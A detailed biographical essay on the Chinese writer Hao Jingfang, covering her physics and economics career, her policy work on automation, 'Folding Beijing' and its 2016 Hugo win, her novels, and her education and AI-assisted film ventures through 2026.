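# Hao Jingfang: physicist, economist, science fiction writer and education entrepreneur

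## Physics, economics and early writing, 2002 to 2018

Hao Jingfang (郝景芳, born in Tianjin in 1984; Hao is the family name) is a Chinese science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, worked as an economist and later founded a children's education company. She is best known for "Folding Beijing", which won the 2016 Hugo Award for Best Novelette, a category for stories of 7,500 to 17,500 words. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, which are annual science fiction prizes.

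### From a writing prize to a doctorate

In Caixin Global's *Award-Winning Sci-Fi Writer Hao Jingfang Sets Her Sights Closer to Home* (2017), Hao said she started writing at 13 or 14, under a Chinese-language teacher who let the class write anything and share it in small groups. In 2002 she won first prize in the fourth New Concept writing competition (新概念作文大赛), a national contest for secondary school students. Most of the writers who came out of the competition wrote about the pains of youth, according to Science and Technology Daily (2016). Hao preferred science fiction, which she had discovered only in her second year of high school, when she was also discovering physics. She went on to study physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

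She received her degree in 2006. She had gone to Paris on an exchange programme to study astrophysics at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. She told Caixin Global that she was a good student but "not one good enough to become a scientist". She estimated that about 95% of physics students ended up in other fields.

That explains why she left physics better than why she chose economics. Her closest explanation for that choice is in an interview that Zou Wenlü (鄒文律, 2024) cites in *崇高、交流、自由*, a study of utopia in Hao's first novel. When Hao was in junior middle school in the late 1990s, China was restructuring its state-owned enterprises, and many of her relatives lost their jobs. From then on, she wanted to know which policies had led to this.

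Hao was already using physics to ask economic questions. In her 2016 essay *I Want to Write A History of Inequality*, she recalled trying to fit the curve of American household incomes to two distributions from her physics courses. These were the black-body curve, which describes how a hot object's radiation is spread across wavelengths, and the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how energy is spread among the particles of a gas. The particles collide at random and exchange energy until the distribution is stable. The number of particles at energy *E* is then proportional to √*E* · e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* a constant. A few particles end up with far more energy than the rest, even though all of them are alike. If incomes followed the same curve, random exchanges alone might explain inequality, and Hao wrote that the thought of something so natural "led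 to despair".

A good fit would not have proved this, because quite different processes can produce the same curve, and a gas has no equivalent of land law or taxes. The essay then turns to institutions. Hao wrote that Chinese dynasties repeatedly shared out land in equal plots and restricted large estates, but the estates came back each time, until mid-dynasty tax reforms accepted unequal ownership as a fact. She saw this as more than a failure of will, because a regime that had blocked land mergers would have kept the country at the level of inefficient household farms. She hoped to write a full history of inequality one day.

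Hao took her doctorate at Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, probably in 2013. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua SEM Alumna, Science Fiction Author HAO Jingfang Won 2016 Hugo Award* gives that year, and Boao Forum for Asia's *HAO Jingfang* (2017) specifies January. Two other sources give 2012: *Hao Jingfang*, a profile by her literary agency, Andrew Nurnberg Associates, and *Hao Jingfang 郝景芳*, an entry in Paper Republic's database of Chinese literature. The earlier date may have arisen because a degree conferred in January usually rests on work from the year before. The agency's profile is also the only source that says she worked part-time as an economist for the International Monetary Fund in 2011 and 2012.

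### Policy research

Hao went straight from her doctorate to the China Development Research Foundation (CDRF) in Beijing, a nonprofit policy research body set up by the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet. The foundation makes no investments, though Hao often had to correct people who thought it did. Government departments and private companies commission studies from it, and the results usually go back to them or to the Center as policy proposals. Every March it also organises the China Development Forum, where executives of the world's largest companies meet Chinese leaders. Hao described the foundation's operations as independent. Its annual review, *2021年刊* (2021), describes it as working "under the leadership" of the Center, so its independence is probably limited to its operations.

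The foundation's work with poor rural children moved her most. It proposed a nutrition programme that became national policy, and it opened village kindergartens in mountain counties for children whose parents had left to work in distant cities. Some of her colleagues spent most of the year in those villages. Hao compared the effort to fighting a house fire with one cup of water, and said the work was her reason for staying in the job even if she won a Hugo.

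She worked in macroeconomics and rose to deputy director of Research Department I. Beijing Normal University's *郝景芳 HAO, Jingfang* lists studies she organised on medium- and long-term growth, income inequality, the quality of schooling and medical care, and the plan to develop Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei as one region. She also built quantitative models of money, bond markets, education and trade. The Berggruen Institute's *Jingfang Hao* adds projects on clusters of big cities, the rise and fall of great nations, the structure of Chinese research and innovation, and the labour market in the era of AI.

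The labour market project produced a long report in August 2018. Hao was one of its four coordinators and one of nine CDRF researchers on the team. Yu Jiantuo (俞建拖) and Li Qiwen (李奇文) wrote the main text, so the conclusions are the group's and nobody can attribute particular passages to her. Its main backer was Sequoia China, a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese AI companies.

Yu and Li treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over tasks one at a time, and an employer can cut the job once machines do the tasks that create its core value. Whether the employer does so depends on technology, cost and how well the law protects workers. To see this happening, the team visited factories in Suzhou, Dongguan and Hangzhou between November 2017 and January 2018. Because they counted industrial automation as AI in a broad sense, much of their evidence concerns robot arms and automated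 warehouses.

Some manufacturers had shed 30% to 40% of their workers in three years. Firms generally bought a machine only if it would pay for itself within two years, and many machines did. In Caixin Global's *AI May Worsen Structural Unemployment in China* (2018), Hao gave the example of a supplier to Apple in Jiangsu province, where equipment costing 130,000 yuan (about $19,000) did the work of two people who together cost the same amount each year, so it paid for itself in a year. The report seems to describe the same case and also gives a payback time of one year, but that doesn't match its labour cost of 15,000 yuan per worker per month, at which the equipment would pay for itself in little more than four months.

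Mass unemployment had not followed, which the report attributes largely to timing. In Dongguan, a subsidy scheme from 2014 to 2016 removed 250,000 production-line jobs, about 5% of the city's registered workforce, but local firms were short of 150,000 to 200,000 skilled technicians a year. In Hangzhou, 37 firms cut a total of 800 production jobs; 539 of the workers moved to other jobs in the same company and 261 left. Another 70 firms that used the technology cut nobody.

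Yu and Li therefore argue that China should automate quickly. The working-age share of the population was already falling, and services, which made up less of the economy than in rich countries, had room to employ people factories no longer needed. A country that waited until its cities and industries had settled would find the same shock harder to absorb. The argument depends on displaced workers finding comparable jobs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for job losses. In one survey of 33 Dongguan firms, 63.5% of the production workers who lost their jobs returned to the labour market. According to the report, other firms hired them, but it gives no figures for their later wages or how long they searched.

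The forecasts for office and service work came from outside partners, some with a commercial interest in the results. Alibaba's research arm studied merchants on the company's own shopping platforms and concluded that smart tools affected about 1.8 million jobs and might replace only 96,000. Boston Consulting Group expected AI to disrupt 23% of Chinese finance jobs by 2027 and to save the remaining staff 27% of their working time. For the whole economy, the report cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation would displace 40 to 45 million full-time workers between 2016 and 2030.

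The report gives less attention to creative work. It lists creative jobs among those that will be hard to automate, but it also describes how Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, which had learned from the work of 519 modern poets, published verse on four Chinese websites under 27 pen names in 2017 with hardly anyone noticing. Although the project's coordinators included a Hugo winner, the report criticizes science fiction for giving the public a misleading picture of AI.

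It recommended spending on people first, above all on preschool and early care in poor villages, and then on vocational training. Yu and Li also proposed trials of a basic income in some poor rural areas, in cities whose mines or oilfields had run out, and in places hit hard by industrial change. They were more cautious about a robot tax, which they wanted to study first. Hao made a suggestion to Caixin Global that was close to the idea behind such a tax. She proposed using the extra profits from AI to strengthen social security and retrain the workers it displaces. "Investing in people is not only for humanitarian purposes," she said, adding that the economy needed it too.

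In the same year she was a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. The date she left the CDRF is less clear. Her Berggruen Institute biography, the only source for an end date, says she was there from 2013 to 2018. Noema's *Hao Jingfang* repeats that biography word for word, but the institute publishes *Noema*, so the two amount to one source. *Travelling in China Feels Like Transferring Between Different Ages*, an interview for Asia Society Switzerland, suggests she stayed longer. It almost certainly dates from June 2019, because it places the 2018 German edition of Hao's novel in the previous year. In it, Désirée Meili described Hao as working at the foundation as deputy director, and Hao did not correct her. Most likely, her regular work there ended in 2018 but she kept the title or some looser tie.

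In 2019 and 2020 Hao was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute's China Center, where she worked on a project about how technology affects social cognition, roughly the way people in a society understand one another and the world. In November 2020 she moderated an online seminar on AI in Chinese science fiction. Other speakers had debated whether "Chineseness" exists in the genre. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* records Hao's view that writers who stay close to what they have lived and observed will produce Chineseness without trying.

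### Stories written on the side

Hao wrote fiction well before she had a research career. Her 2011 collection *Star Travellers* gathers 14 novellas from 2005 to 2010, according to Uncanny Magazine's *Hao Jingfang*, so the earliest date from her undergraduate years. An early success was "Summer at Grandma's House", published in the magazine *Science Fiction World* in 2007 and in English in *Clarkesworld* in 2015. Accounts differ on how well it did at the Yinhe (Galaxy) Awards, a Chinese science fiction prize. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hao Jingfang* lists the story as a nominee for a readers' award, while Zou includes a 2007 Galaxy Award among her honours without naming the story.

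In "Invisible Planets" (2010), a narrator describes a series of planets to a listener, each with its own forms of life. The story is modelled on Italo Calvino's novel *Invisible Cities*, in which Marco Polo describes cities to Kublai Khan. Calvino's Polo is really describing Venice, and the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests that many of Hao's planets are Beijing in the same way. Ken Liu translated the story in 2013 and later borrowed its title for an anthology of Chinese science fiction.

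Science fiction suited Hao because it let her change the conditions of a society and examine one problem by itself. She told Meili it was like a physicist separating one gas from ordinary air in a laboratory to study it alone. A realist novelist has to deal with society as a whole, where each problem is tied to many others.

Hao's writing earned her little before the Hugo. She told Caixin Global that a book sold 5,000 to 10,000 copies and earned her about 10,000 yuan. In her 2016 essay she said that she was not a full-time writer and would not become one, and described her job as the main stream of her life and writing as bubbles in a tributary. She told Meili that she wrote at night, while *Chinese Science Fiction Beyond Politics* (Mascara Literary Review, 2018) reports that she wrote in the early morning. She said that the more she saw during the day, the more she wanted to write afterwards.

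Hao told Xinmin Evening News (2016) that the executives she heard at the foundation's conferences seemed to her to care about the poor only as abstract numbers, and to live their whole lives between one five-star hotel and the next. For a time she lived on the outskirts of Beijing, where the neighbours downstairs talked to her about money, illness and their faraway children. She drew on both experiences when she wrote "Folding Beijing".

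## "Folding Beijing", the 2016 Hugo Award and the novels

Hao got the idea for the story one morning at a crowded street market, where people were bargaining over cheap goods. She realised that Beijing contained groups of people who hardly ever met. She told Deborah Stanish of Uncanny Magazine that she and her friends had good educations and comfortable jobs, and could hope for better. They ranked below a few powerful people whom the public rarely saw, and above the labourers who kept the city running and couldn't afford to shop where she did. In the story, these groups live on the same ground at different times.

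### How the city folds

In Uncanny Magazine's *Folding Beijing*, the ground inside Beijing's Sixth Ring Road turns over every 24 hours. First Space is on one side. Second Space and Third Space share the other, where one set of buildings folds away as the other extends. First Space has the surface from six in the morning until six the next morning. Second Space then has it until ten at night, and Third Space has it until six, when First Space returns. While one space is active, gas from their beds keeps the residents of the other two asleep.

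| | People | Share of people | Hours in each 48 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Space | 5 million | 6.25% | 24 | 50% |
| Second Space | 25 million | 31.25% | 16 | 33.3% |
| Third Space | 50 million | 62.5% | 8 | 16.7% |

First Space therefore gets half the time for one-sixteenth of the population. Its residents have three times as many hours on the surface as residents of Third Space, and share the surface with a tenth as many people. Third Space residents are awake for the equivalent of 61 days a year. Lao Dao, the main character, is 48 and has lived in Third Space since birth, so he has been awake for about eight years of his life.

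Pay is distributed more unequally than time. Lao Dao earns 10,000 yuan a month sorting rubbish. A graduate student in Second Space earns about 100,000 a month as an intern, and a bank assistant in First Space earns 100,000 a week for working half days. Lao Dao has given up breakfast so that he can afford to send Tangtang, a girl he found abandoned outside the waste station, to a kindergarten with music and dance lessons. He calculates that a year without breakfast would pay for two months of fees, but he counts thirty breakfasts a month, which seems to be a slip, since he wakes only every other day.

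### Lao Dao's errand

Lao Dao finds a bottle in the rubbish with a message inside. It leads him to Qin Tian, the graduate student, who offers him 200,000 yuan to carry a love letter to a woman in First Space and bring back her reply. Crossing between the spaces without permission can mean months in prison. Lao Dao crosses by climbing over the edge of the ground while it turns. The woman, Yi Yan, is married, and she offers Lao Dao 100,000 yuan to hide this from Qin Tian. He despises himself for wanting the money, but he thinks of Tangtang and takes it.

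Patrol robots then catch Lao Dao outside a park. Lao Ge, an official who also grew up in Third Space, rescues him and takes him to a banquet for the folding city's fiftieth anniversary. There Lao Dao overhears Yi Yan's husband, Wu Wen, proposing a chemical process that would handle the city's waste without workers. The man in charge of city operations turns it down, asking what Wu Wen would do with the tens of millions of people who would lose their jobs.

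The same man nearly kills Lao Dao without knowing he exists. He delays the ground's turn so that staff can reprint a conference document, then reverses the turn because Wu Wen has left a data key in the banquet hall. The closing ground traps Lao Dao's leg. Lao Dao eventually limps home, gives a rent collector 10,000 yuan to end his neighbours' quarrel over a heating charge, looks in on Tangtang and leaves for work.

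### Why the city keeps the work

Twenty million people in Third Space, two in every five, work in waste. Over dinner, Lao Ge explains why. As wages rise and machines get cheaper, employers replace people with machines, so output and unemployment grow together. The farms and factories outside the city already run with almost no workers. Laws that protect workers make them more expensive, which gives employers another reason to automate. European governments had shared out the remaining jobs by cutting working hours, which Lao Ge thinks made their economies less dynamic. He prefers Beijing's answer, which was to "reduce the time a certain portion of the population spends living" and find ways to keep them busy.

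This is closer to the European policy than he admits. Lao Dao works five hours in every 48, or 17.5 hours a week. A European on those hours would have most of the week free, but Lao Dao is awake for only eight of every 48 hours, so his shift takes up more than half of his waking time.

Lao Ge also has a theory about money. The government had tried printing it, but unemployment didn't fall as predicted by the Phillips curve, a textbook relation in which unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. In the folding city, people who can get loans spend the new money, and Lao Ge says the price of basic goods doesn't change, so the poor hardly notice inflation.

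The prices at the street stalls make that hard to believe. A plate of twice-cooked pork costs 340 yuan in Third Space, and the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* puts the story's food prices at ten times real prices. Lao Ge also never explains who pays twenty million people for work that machines would do more cheaply. The savings from the machines could perhaps support them without jobs, but nobody at the banquet considers this. A secretary tells Wu Wen that employment is the number one concern and that others have suggested similar technology before.

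Hao had heard a real version of this exchange at a conference on environmental management, where someone proposed sorting Beijing's rubbish automatically. An official replied that the rubbish went to a place in Hebei province, where it gave tens of thousands of people a living. Hao told Stanish that such officials mixed compassion with indifference. She called this style of government "paternalistic" and expected it to continue. In 2018 she helped coordinate a report on automation that recommended automating quickly and spending on the people affected, roughly the reverse of the fictional official's policy.

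In the essay about her planned history of inequality, Hao called "Folding Beijing" perhaps the most vivid of the ways she had thought about the subject, but certainly not the most important. She also pointed out that some small countries and city-states near the top of the global economy had mostly achieved equality, while much larger populations further down remained poor. A reader could take the story's three spaces to represent the world as easily as Beijing.

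Two years later, Hao used the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's total energy, to explain urban inequality to Mascara Literary Review. If Beijing is a system with three spaces, she said, the distribution among them is extremely unequal when the system is at its maximum energy or in a stable state. She concluded that a megacity that keeps expanding will divide into classes. She thought people could make the division milder or harsher but would never achieve complete equality, so they should concentrate on fair opportunities.

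She gave no equation, and the idea, like her attempt as a student to fit incomes to the energies of a gas, works better as a metaphor. It also fits the plot poorly, because much of the inequality in the story results from people's decisions. More than eighty million construction workers wanted to stay in the city they had built, but the authorities let in no more than twenty million. Officials then kept the machines out.

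### From a student forum to the Hugo

Hao planned the story for about a month and wrote it in three days. She posted it in December 2012 on newsmth, a bulletin board that grew out of Tsinghua University, and two Chinese magazines printed it in 2014. Ken Liu's translation appeared in *Uncanny Magazine* at the start of 2015. The forum date makes the source of the banquet scene less certain, because if Hao joined the CDRF in January 2013, she posted the story before she began organising conferences there. She may have attended some as a student or revised the scene before it went to print.

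"Folding Beijing" won the Hugo for best novelette on 20 August 2016, at the World Science Fiction Convention in Kansas City. Hao was the first Chinese woman to win a Hugo, a year after Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* became the first translated Chinese work to win one. The Hugo Awards' *2016 Hugo Awards* lists Brooke Bolander's "And You Shall Know Her by the Trail of Dead" second and Stephen King's "Obits" third, followed by "No Award", which voters can rank above anything they think undeserving. David VanDyke's "What Price Humanity?" and Cheah Kai Wai's "Flashpoint: Titan" finished below "No Award".

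Members cast 2,560 ballots in the category, ranking the finalists. When a finalist was eliminated, each of its ballots passed to that voter's next choice. The race for first place was close until King's story was eliminated, according to From the Heart of Europe's *Second of three posts* (2016), which analyses the official statistics. Enough of King's voters had ranked Hao next for her to beat Bolander by 1,201 votes to 944.

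The Rabid Puppies, a campaign run by the right-wing writer and editor Vox Day, had listed "Folding Beijing" on its slate. Its supporters nominated from this common list to fill the ballot. File 770's *Measuring The Rabid Puppies Slate's Impact on the Final Hugo Ballot* (2016) found that 64 of the slate's 81 recommendations became finalists, including every novelette except Bolander's, which reached the ballot only because Jonathan Moeller, another of Vox Day's picks, declined. A related campaign, the Sad Puppies, published a looser list of recommendations that named both Hao and Bolander.

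Hao would most likely have been a finalist without the slate, but only narrowly. Women Write About Comics' *2016 Without Rabid Puppies* (2016) estimates that about 400 slate supporters made nominations. Subtracting 400 from Hao's total leaves 176, enough for fourth place, which implies that she received 576 in all. The last two places on that reconstructed ballot went to stories with 157 nominations each, so Hao would have dropped out if more than 419 of her nominations came from the slate. *The 2016 Hugo Awards* (2016), a critic's blog post on the results, cites an estimate of 450 slate supporters across all categories, but they probably didn't all nominate novelettes.

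The slate almost certainly didn't decide the final vote. By the same estimate, only about 160 of its supporters voted in that round, for which many would have had to buy a new membership. Hao won by 257 votes, so she would have beaten Bolander even without those 160 votes. The listing also didn't turn other voters against her, although they ranked "No Award" above many of the slate's choices that year.

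### Readers and film-makers

Foreign readers had noticed the story before it won the Hugo. In Frog in Well's post *Folding Beijing* (2015), a historian who assigned it in a course on East Asian history was amused that a graduate student was the bridge between rich and poor. The story was also a finalist for two American prizes, the Locus and the Sturgeon. In China it was a finalist for the Xingyun (Nebula) Award, one of the country's main science fiction prizes, and the Hugo nomination brought Hao a burst of media attention.

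Some readers complained online that it was hardly science fiction because it stayed so close to present-day China. Hao answered that science fiction about social life had as much value as the kind built on technology, and that tastes differ.

Nobody rebels in "Folding Beijing". The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests that two other Chinese writers, Ma Boyong or Han Song, might have treated such a city as a cause for dissent, whereas Hao's characters accept it "with a shrug" and get on with their own affairs. Hao avoided an uprising on purpose, because she thought it a cliché of the genre and found it naive to suppose that one hero could solve a deep social problem. She compared her characters to actors who love, quarrel and suffer on a tilted stage, where only the audience can see the tilt.

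That defence doesn't fully apply to Lao Dao, because Lao Ge has explained the tilt to him over dinner. Lao Dao asks himself what good it does to see things clearly when he can't change them. Yi Yan's money humiliates him, but he has no way to act on the feeling. His young neighbour Ah Bei does fight back over the heating charge, though her fight is with an old woman who lives on the same floor. The story is persuasive about why people with so little time take their anger out on whoever is nearest, but it offers less insight into how such a city might change.

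Hao has described her purpose in different ways. Zhou reported in 2016, in *Young writer's fantastical tale of class inequality in Beijing earns her Hugo*, that Hao wanted "Folding Beijing" to expose society's injustices. In 2018 Hao told *Mascara Literary Review* that she had not intended the story to be read politically, that she was not a dystopian writer and that the story didn't represent her work. She said most of her fiction concerned human existence and the line between reality and invention. That description fits "Invisible Planets", but "The Last Brave Man", published in English in 2013, follows the clones of a politically persecuted man until the authorities catch and execute the last of them.

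She also planned to extend "Folding Beijing" into a novel, with the original as its preface, and set aside August 2018 to April 2019 to write it. The novel would contain no revolt, because she thought most people in such a society would consider the bargain fair.

Hao announced the film in April 2017 under the title *Folding City*, with Josh Kim directing for the Chinese company Wanda Media. It was still in development in 2026. A short film, also called "Folding City", was made with AI.

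### *Vagabonds*

Hao's first novel to appear in English was *Vagabonds*, which Liu translated in 2020. She had published it in Chinese years before the Hugo. The novel takes place in 2201, long after Mars won its independence from Earth in a war. Luoying, an eighteen-year-old dancer, comes home to Mars with a group of friends after five years of study on Earth.

The Martians live in a city of glass. Each adult joins a workshop, usually for life, and puts new work and discoveries into a central archive that everyone can use. The state provides a home and an income, so nobody has to sell ideas to live. People on Earth can change jobs, homes and cities as they please, but ideas are merchandise there, and artists have to make what sells. The students enjoyed Earth's freedom and now find Martian security confining, but they have also seen enough of Earth's commerce to doubt that it is the answer.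 Mars has much of the equality that the folding city lacks, and Hao examines the drawbacks of both societies equally closely.

M. L. Clark, reviewing the novel for *Strange Horizons* in August 2020, identified two main themes: how hard it is to understand another culture from inside one's own, and how hard it is to understand one's own from within. Clark thought the English version played down the book's philosophy to suit what English-language readers expect of a space novel. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* interprets the years on Earth as a metaphor for the gulf between childhood and adulthood. In 2021 *Vagabonds* was shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the year's best science fiction novel, but lost to Laura Jean McKay's *The Animals in That Country*.

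Accounts differ on what Liu translated as *Vagabonds*. Hao published two early novels, *Wandering Maearth* (流浪玛厄斯) in 2011 or 2012 and *Return to Charon* (回到卡戎) in 2012 or 2013. The *Encyclopedia* says *Vagabonds* is *Return to Charon* alone, and describes *Wandering Maearth* as an unrelated book about dreams that turn into collectable crystals. Clark treats *Vagabonds* as a combination of the two.

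Clark is probably right. The first book appears to belong to the same story, since "Maearth" is the name of the ship that travels between Mars and Earth. In 2016 Hao published *Stray Sky* (流浪苍穹), whose Chinese title is also the one usually given for *Vagabonds*. A 2018 list of her novels in *Mascara Literary Review* has *Stray Sky* in place of the two earlier books. The title of the 2018 German edition, *Wandernde Himmel* ("wandering skies"), also matches the Chinese one.

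### Later novels

*Born in 1984* (生于一九八四, 2016) has little science fiction in it. Hao called it a "non-autobiographical autobiography", and it tells the life stories of a young woman, born in the same year as Hao, and the woman's father. The *Encyclopedia* places the book in the tradition of Chinese popular science writing that flourished after Mao's death, though the title will remind Western readers of George Orwell. In one of that tradition's best-known stories, from 1978, a boy reporter tours a marvellous future. Hao's heroine belongs to a generation that grew up to live in something like that future, and she doesn't know what to do with it.

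*Jumpnauts* (宇宙跃迁者) came out in Chinese in 2021 and in Liu's English translation in 2024. Two blocs, the Pacific League of Nations and the Atlantic Division of Nations, are close to war when three young people in the Pacific League realise that an alien civilisation is sending messages to Earth. They try to reach the visitors before either side can attack them. The plot fits what Hao said in 2018 about her next novel, that it would deal with connection and conflict among civilisations. In a March 2024 review for *Lightspeed*, Chris Kluwe described it as the first book of a trilogy. Hao has since reused the folding image from "Folding Beijing" in the title of 折叠宇宙：吞噬文明, roughly "Folding Universe: Devouring Civilisation".

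## Tongxing Academy and the companies she runs now

Ten months after the Hugo, Hao was starting an education venture. She explained why in *Education must foster creativity* (2017), an article for the World Economic Forum. It starts from the gap between rich and poor and the effects of AI, the two problems in "Folding Beijing".

### The case for teaching creativity

Hao listed several causes of the widening gap and ranked automation first. She expected AI to take over repeatable work and the new jobs to require creative thinking, which many school systems neglected. Welfare could help people survive the change but "cannot help create hope", so she concluded that only education could deal with the inequality to come. In her view, specialists would have to design programmes with creative thinking as their main goal, and every child would need access to them.

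Hao disputed the common belief that only a few people have a gift for creativity. She said psychologists had found shared traits in the way creative people think, though she didn't name the studies. One is the ability to move between divergent thinking, which produces many possible ideas, and convergent thinking, which narrows them to an answer. Pupils can practise this if teachers ask open questions and let them work out their own solutions. The other obstacle was cost, because good education had depended on distinguished teachers in the same room as their pupils. Hao expected online courses, apps, AI and cheaper teacher training to remove that limit.

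The argument is stronger on fairness than on unemployment. Creative schooling for everyone would give poor children a better chance at the new jobs, but it wouldn't determine how many of those jobs employers created. The CDRF's 2018 automation report allowed for this by proposing both better schooling and trials of a basic income.

Hao also complained that education in many countries had become a "high-price commodity" that an elite used to protect its status. In "Folding Beijing", Lao Dao goes without breakfast to buy Tangtang a little education. Selling creative courses to parents who could afford them risked making the problem worse, and Hao responded by spending the proceeds on free teaching.

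### Free lessons and paying families

Hao and her friends first called the venture WePlan. Its Chinese name is Tongxing (童行), which she translates as "we go together". The first character means "child" and sounds like the one for "together". The word "We" was so common that English names beginning with it were hard to register, so she settled on Tongxing Academy.

The venture combined free and paid teaching from its first summer. Beijing Review's *Lessons for Life* (2017) describes a week-long writing camp at Dandelion School, a middle school for migrant workers' children in southwest Beijing. The pupils watched animated films to see how storytelling works, then made up their own stories, with paintings and narration. One girl wrote about a dying flower that cried for help. Hao planned a similar class for the children of Beijing residents, whose parents would pay. She promised that the classes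 she taught herself would be free and only for migrant workers' children.

Hao knew about these children from her policy work at the CDRF. Most were born in Beijing. She found them far more literate than children whose parents had left them behind in the countryside, so the camp helped a disadvantaged group, but not the worst-off.

By 2019 Tongxing was also working in mountain villages. Hao told Meili that the children there had no books except their textbooks, and that most had no internet access. Tongxing sent teachers to give science and art lessons, but there were too many schools for its staff to cover, so it gave local teachers lesson guides, materials and activities, with some simple online training. It was also developing an app, "Watch Your Campus", in which cartoon teachers gave the lessons. Hao wanted to distribute it free in poor provinces, where even grandparents had mobile phones.

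Well-off families in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other coastal cities paid for this work by buying courses and places at summer and winter camps. Hao said the model had worked for two years, though she gave no figures for sales, profits or the number of villages reached.

A paid course can serve her second aim this way, but each sale also gives another advantage to a child who already has many. The gap narrows only if the free lessons help poor children more than the paid ones help rich children. That is plausible for a single lesson, since a science class probably matters more to a child with no other access to science. It is less plausible for the whole programme if city children attended entire camps while village children occasionally saw a visiting teacher. The model also made the amount of free teaching depend on how much wealthy parents bought.

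Sources give conflicting descriptions of Tongxing's legal form. WISE's *Ms Jingfang Hao*, an undated speaker biography from an education conference in Qatar, calls WePlan a "non-profit education platform" for preschool children. *Beijing Review* called Tongxing a charitable organisation. Meili called it a company in one of her interview questions, and the note at the end calls it a charity. Hao spoke of a "social enterprise" that sold courses "for profit".

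Tongxing's fees don't show whether it was a non-profit, because a non-profit can sell courses as long as its owners don't take the surplus. But Hao's account deserves more weight than the WISE biography, which dates her physics degree to 2016, ten years late. Tongxing was most likely a company that spent some of its profits on charitable teaching, but only its registration could confirm that.

### What the courses taught

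Tongxing taught general education (通识教育), which combines science, history, art and social knowledge rather than preparing children for school examinations. By June 2020 it had three online courses, according to *雨果奖得主郝景芳创立的“童行学院”教的是什么?* (2020), a promotional article on the parenting channel of Huanqiu, a Chinese news site.

| Course | Ages | Format | Content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Journey (世界之旅) | 3–6 | Audio | Countries on each continent | Free |
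| Journey of Thought (哲思之旅) | 4–8 | Audio | 500 questions on 25 themes | Paid |
| Journey through Time and Space (时空之旅) | 5–9 | Animated game in an app | 100 lessons, from the origin of the universe to the future of humanity | Paid |

The 25 themes of the second course fall under a few large questions. "Who am I?" covers the body, food and clothes, while "Where do I come from?" moves from China to the Earth, the Sun and the universe. In the game, the child takes a spaceship to important moments in history. Huanqiu traces the game to Harvard's general education system without explaining what Tongxing borrowed. Harvard designed that programme for undergraduates, so the common element is probably the breadth of subjects. Tongxing also sold live online project classes, weekend classes and camps, and planned further courses on the classics, heroes and the self.

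The free course also advertised the paid ones. Children who completed its tasks could unlock rewards, including a code for the Journey of Thought, a paid game, so a family could get at least some of the paid material without paying. Huanqiu mentions no free version of the game for poor provinces, and it is unclear whether the game grew out of the app that Hao had described to Meili a year earlier. Huanqiu also gives no prices, so it is hard to judge how far Tongxing had moved from the "high-price commodity" she objected to.

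The formats that were cheapest to share were also the least suited to teaching creativity. In 2019 the cartoon teachers could only tell a child whether an answer was correct, which left little room for divergent thinking. The Dandelion camp came much closer to what Hao had recommended in 2017, but it needed adults in the room. She hoped to use AI to let the cartoon teachers respond to children's own questions. If that worked, an app could offer some of a camp's conversation for the price of a recording.

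### From audio courses to robots

In *专访郝景芳*, an October 2026 interview in Yangcheng Evening News, Hao said she had written science fiction for children since the business began. She had kept adjusting the balance between teaching sound knowledge and values and giving children something they enjoyed. Audio courses came first, followed by the game-based app. She then wondered whether she could write books that children would really love, which led to *Galaxy Academy* (银河学院), a series about the adventures of a schoolboy named Ling Xiaobu. The first set appeared in 2025 and the second in 2026.

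Li Bingcun reported in *Sci-fi author embraces AI to bring stories to screen* (*China Daily*, April 2026) that Hao had started with online education, later brought AI into it, and now planned to make educational desktop robots. Li doesn't describe what the robots would do, but one that could talk with a child would be a natural successor to the cartoon teachers.

Hao was still making the case for AI in education in November. Sina's *江苏中小学全面开设AI通识教育课* (2026), a short item from the state broadcaster's finance channel, reports that Jiangsu province had begun a project to bring general AI education to all its primary and secondary schools. One of its hashtags attributes to Hao the view that AI can end the shortage of good teachers. This is a stronger version of her 2017 argument about cost. AI can probably give many more children patient explanations and answers to their questions. But a child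 in a mountain village would still need a device, a connection and time to study, and Hao found in 2019 that most of the children Tongxing taught in such villages lacked internet access.

### The Shenzhen companies

In early April 2026 Hao registered two One Person Companies in Shenzhen, a process that took two days. A One Person Company is run by a single founder who relies on AI tools and outside partners. Huanqiu's *“超级个体”登场* describes a community in the city's Nanshan district where nearly 200 of these companies work side by side, some from a single desk, and can find a supplier on another floor. Xiao Chenxi, a founder there who trained in medicine and couldn't program, runs a medical AI company whose technical team is made up of more than a dozen AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

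Hao joined a similar community in Shenzhen's Longgang district, in a 16,000-square-metre park for AI film and television production. She still works mainly from Beijing. She said she chose Shenzhen because its government had moved early to support such companies. Using AI agents for programming and product work in 2025 had given her the confidence to enter fields she didn't know.

The Shenzhen companies are meant to bring her fiction to the screen, starting with *Galaxy Academy*. Hao had licensed her stories to other producers before, including for the long-delayed film of "Folding Beijing". Science fiction is expensive to film because the costumes, sets and characters all have to be invented. She told Li that a high-quality production often cost well over 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million), and that AI could bring this down to several million.

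That would be a reduction of more than 90%, but it is an estimate for work her studio had yet to finance. The two figures are also for different products, since Hao accepted that AI-generated video might not yet be good enough and was counting on rapid improvement. By October she was describing a mixed method to *Yangcheng Evening News*, in which the lead actors film a few scenes where human performances matter most and AI generates the rest. This would cost more than generating the whole film.

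Her plans also weaken her 2017 forecast that AI would take over repeatable work and people would find new jobs in creative work. Inventing the look of a fictional world is creative work, and in 2026 she was relying on AI to do much of it cheaply. Learning to think creatively may still give a child an advantage, but it no longer offers the protection Hao described.

### Three people and four companies

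By April 2026 Hao had four companies and had used AI to reduce their combined staff to about three people. Outside partners did much of the remaining work. She hoped that small firms in the Shenzhen community would together cover the rest of the business, from marketing to foreign sales.

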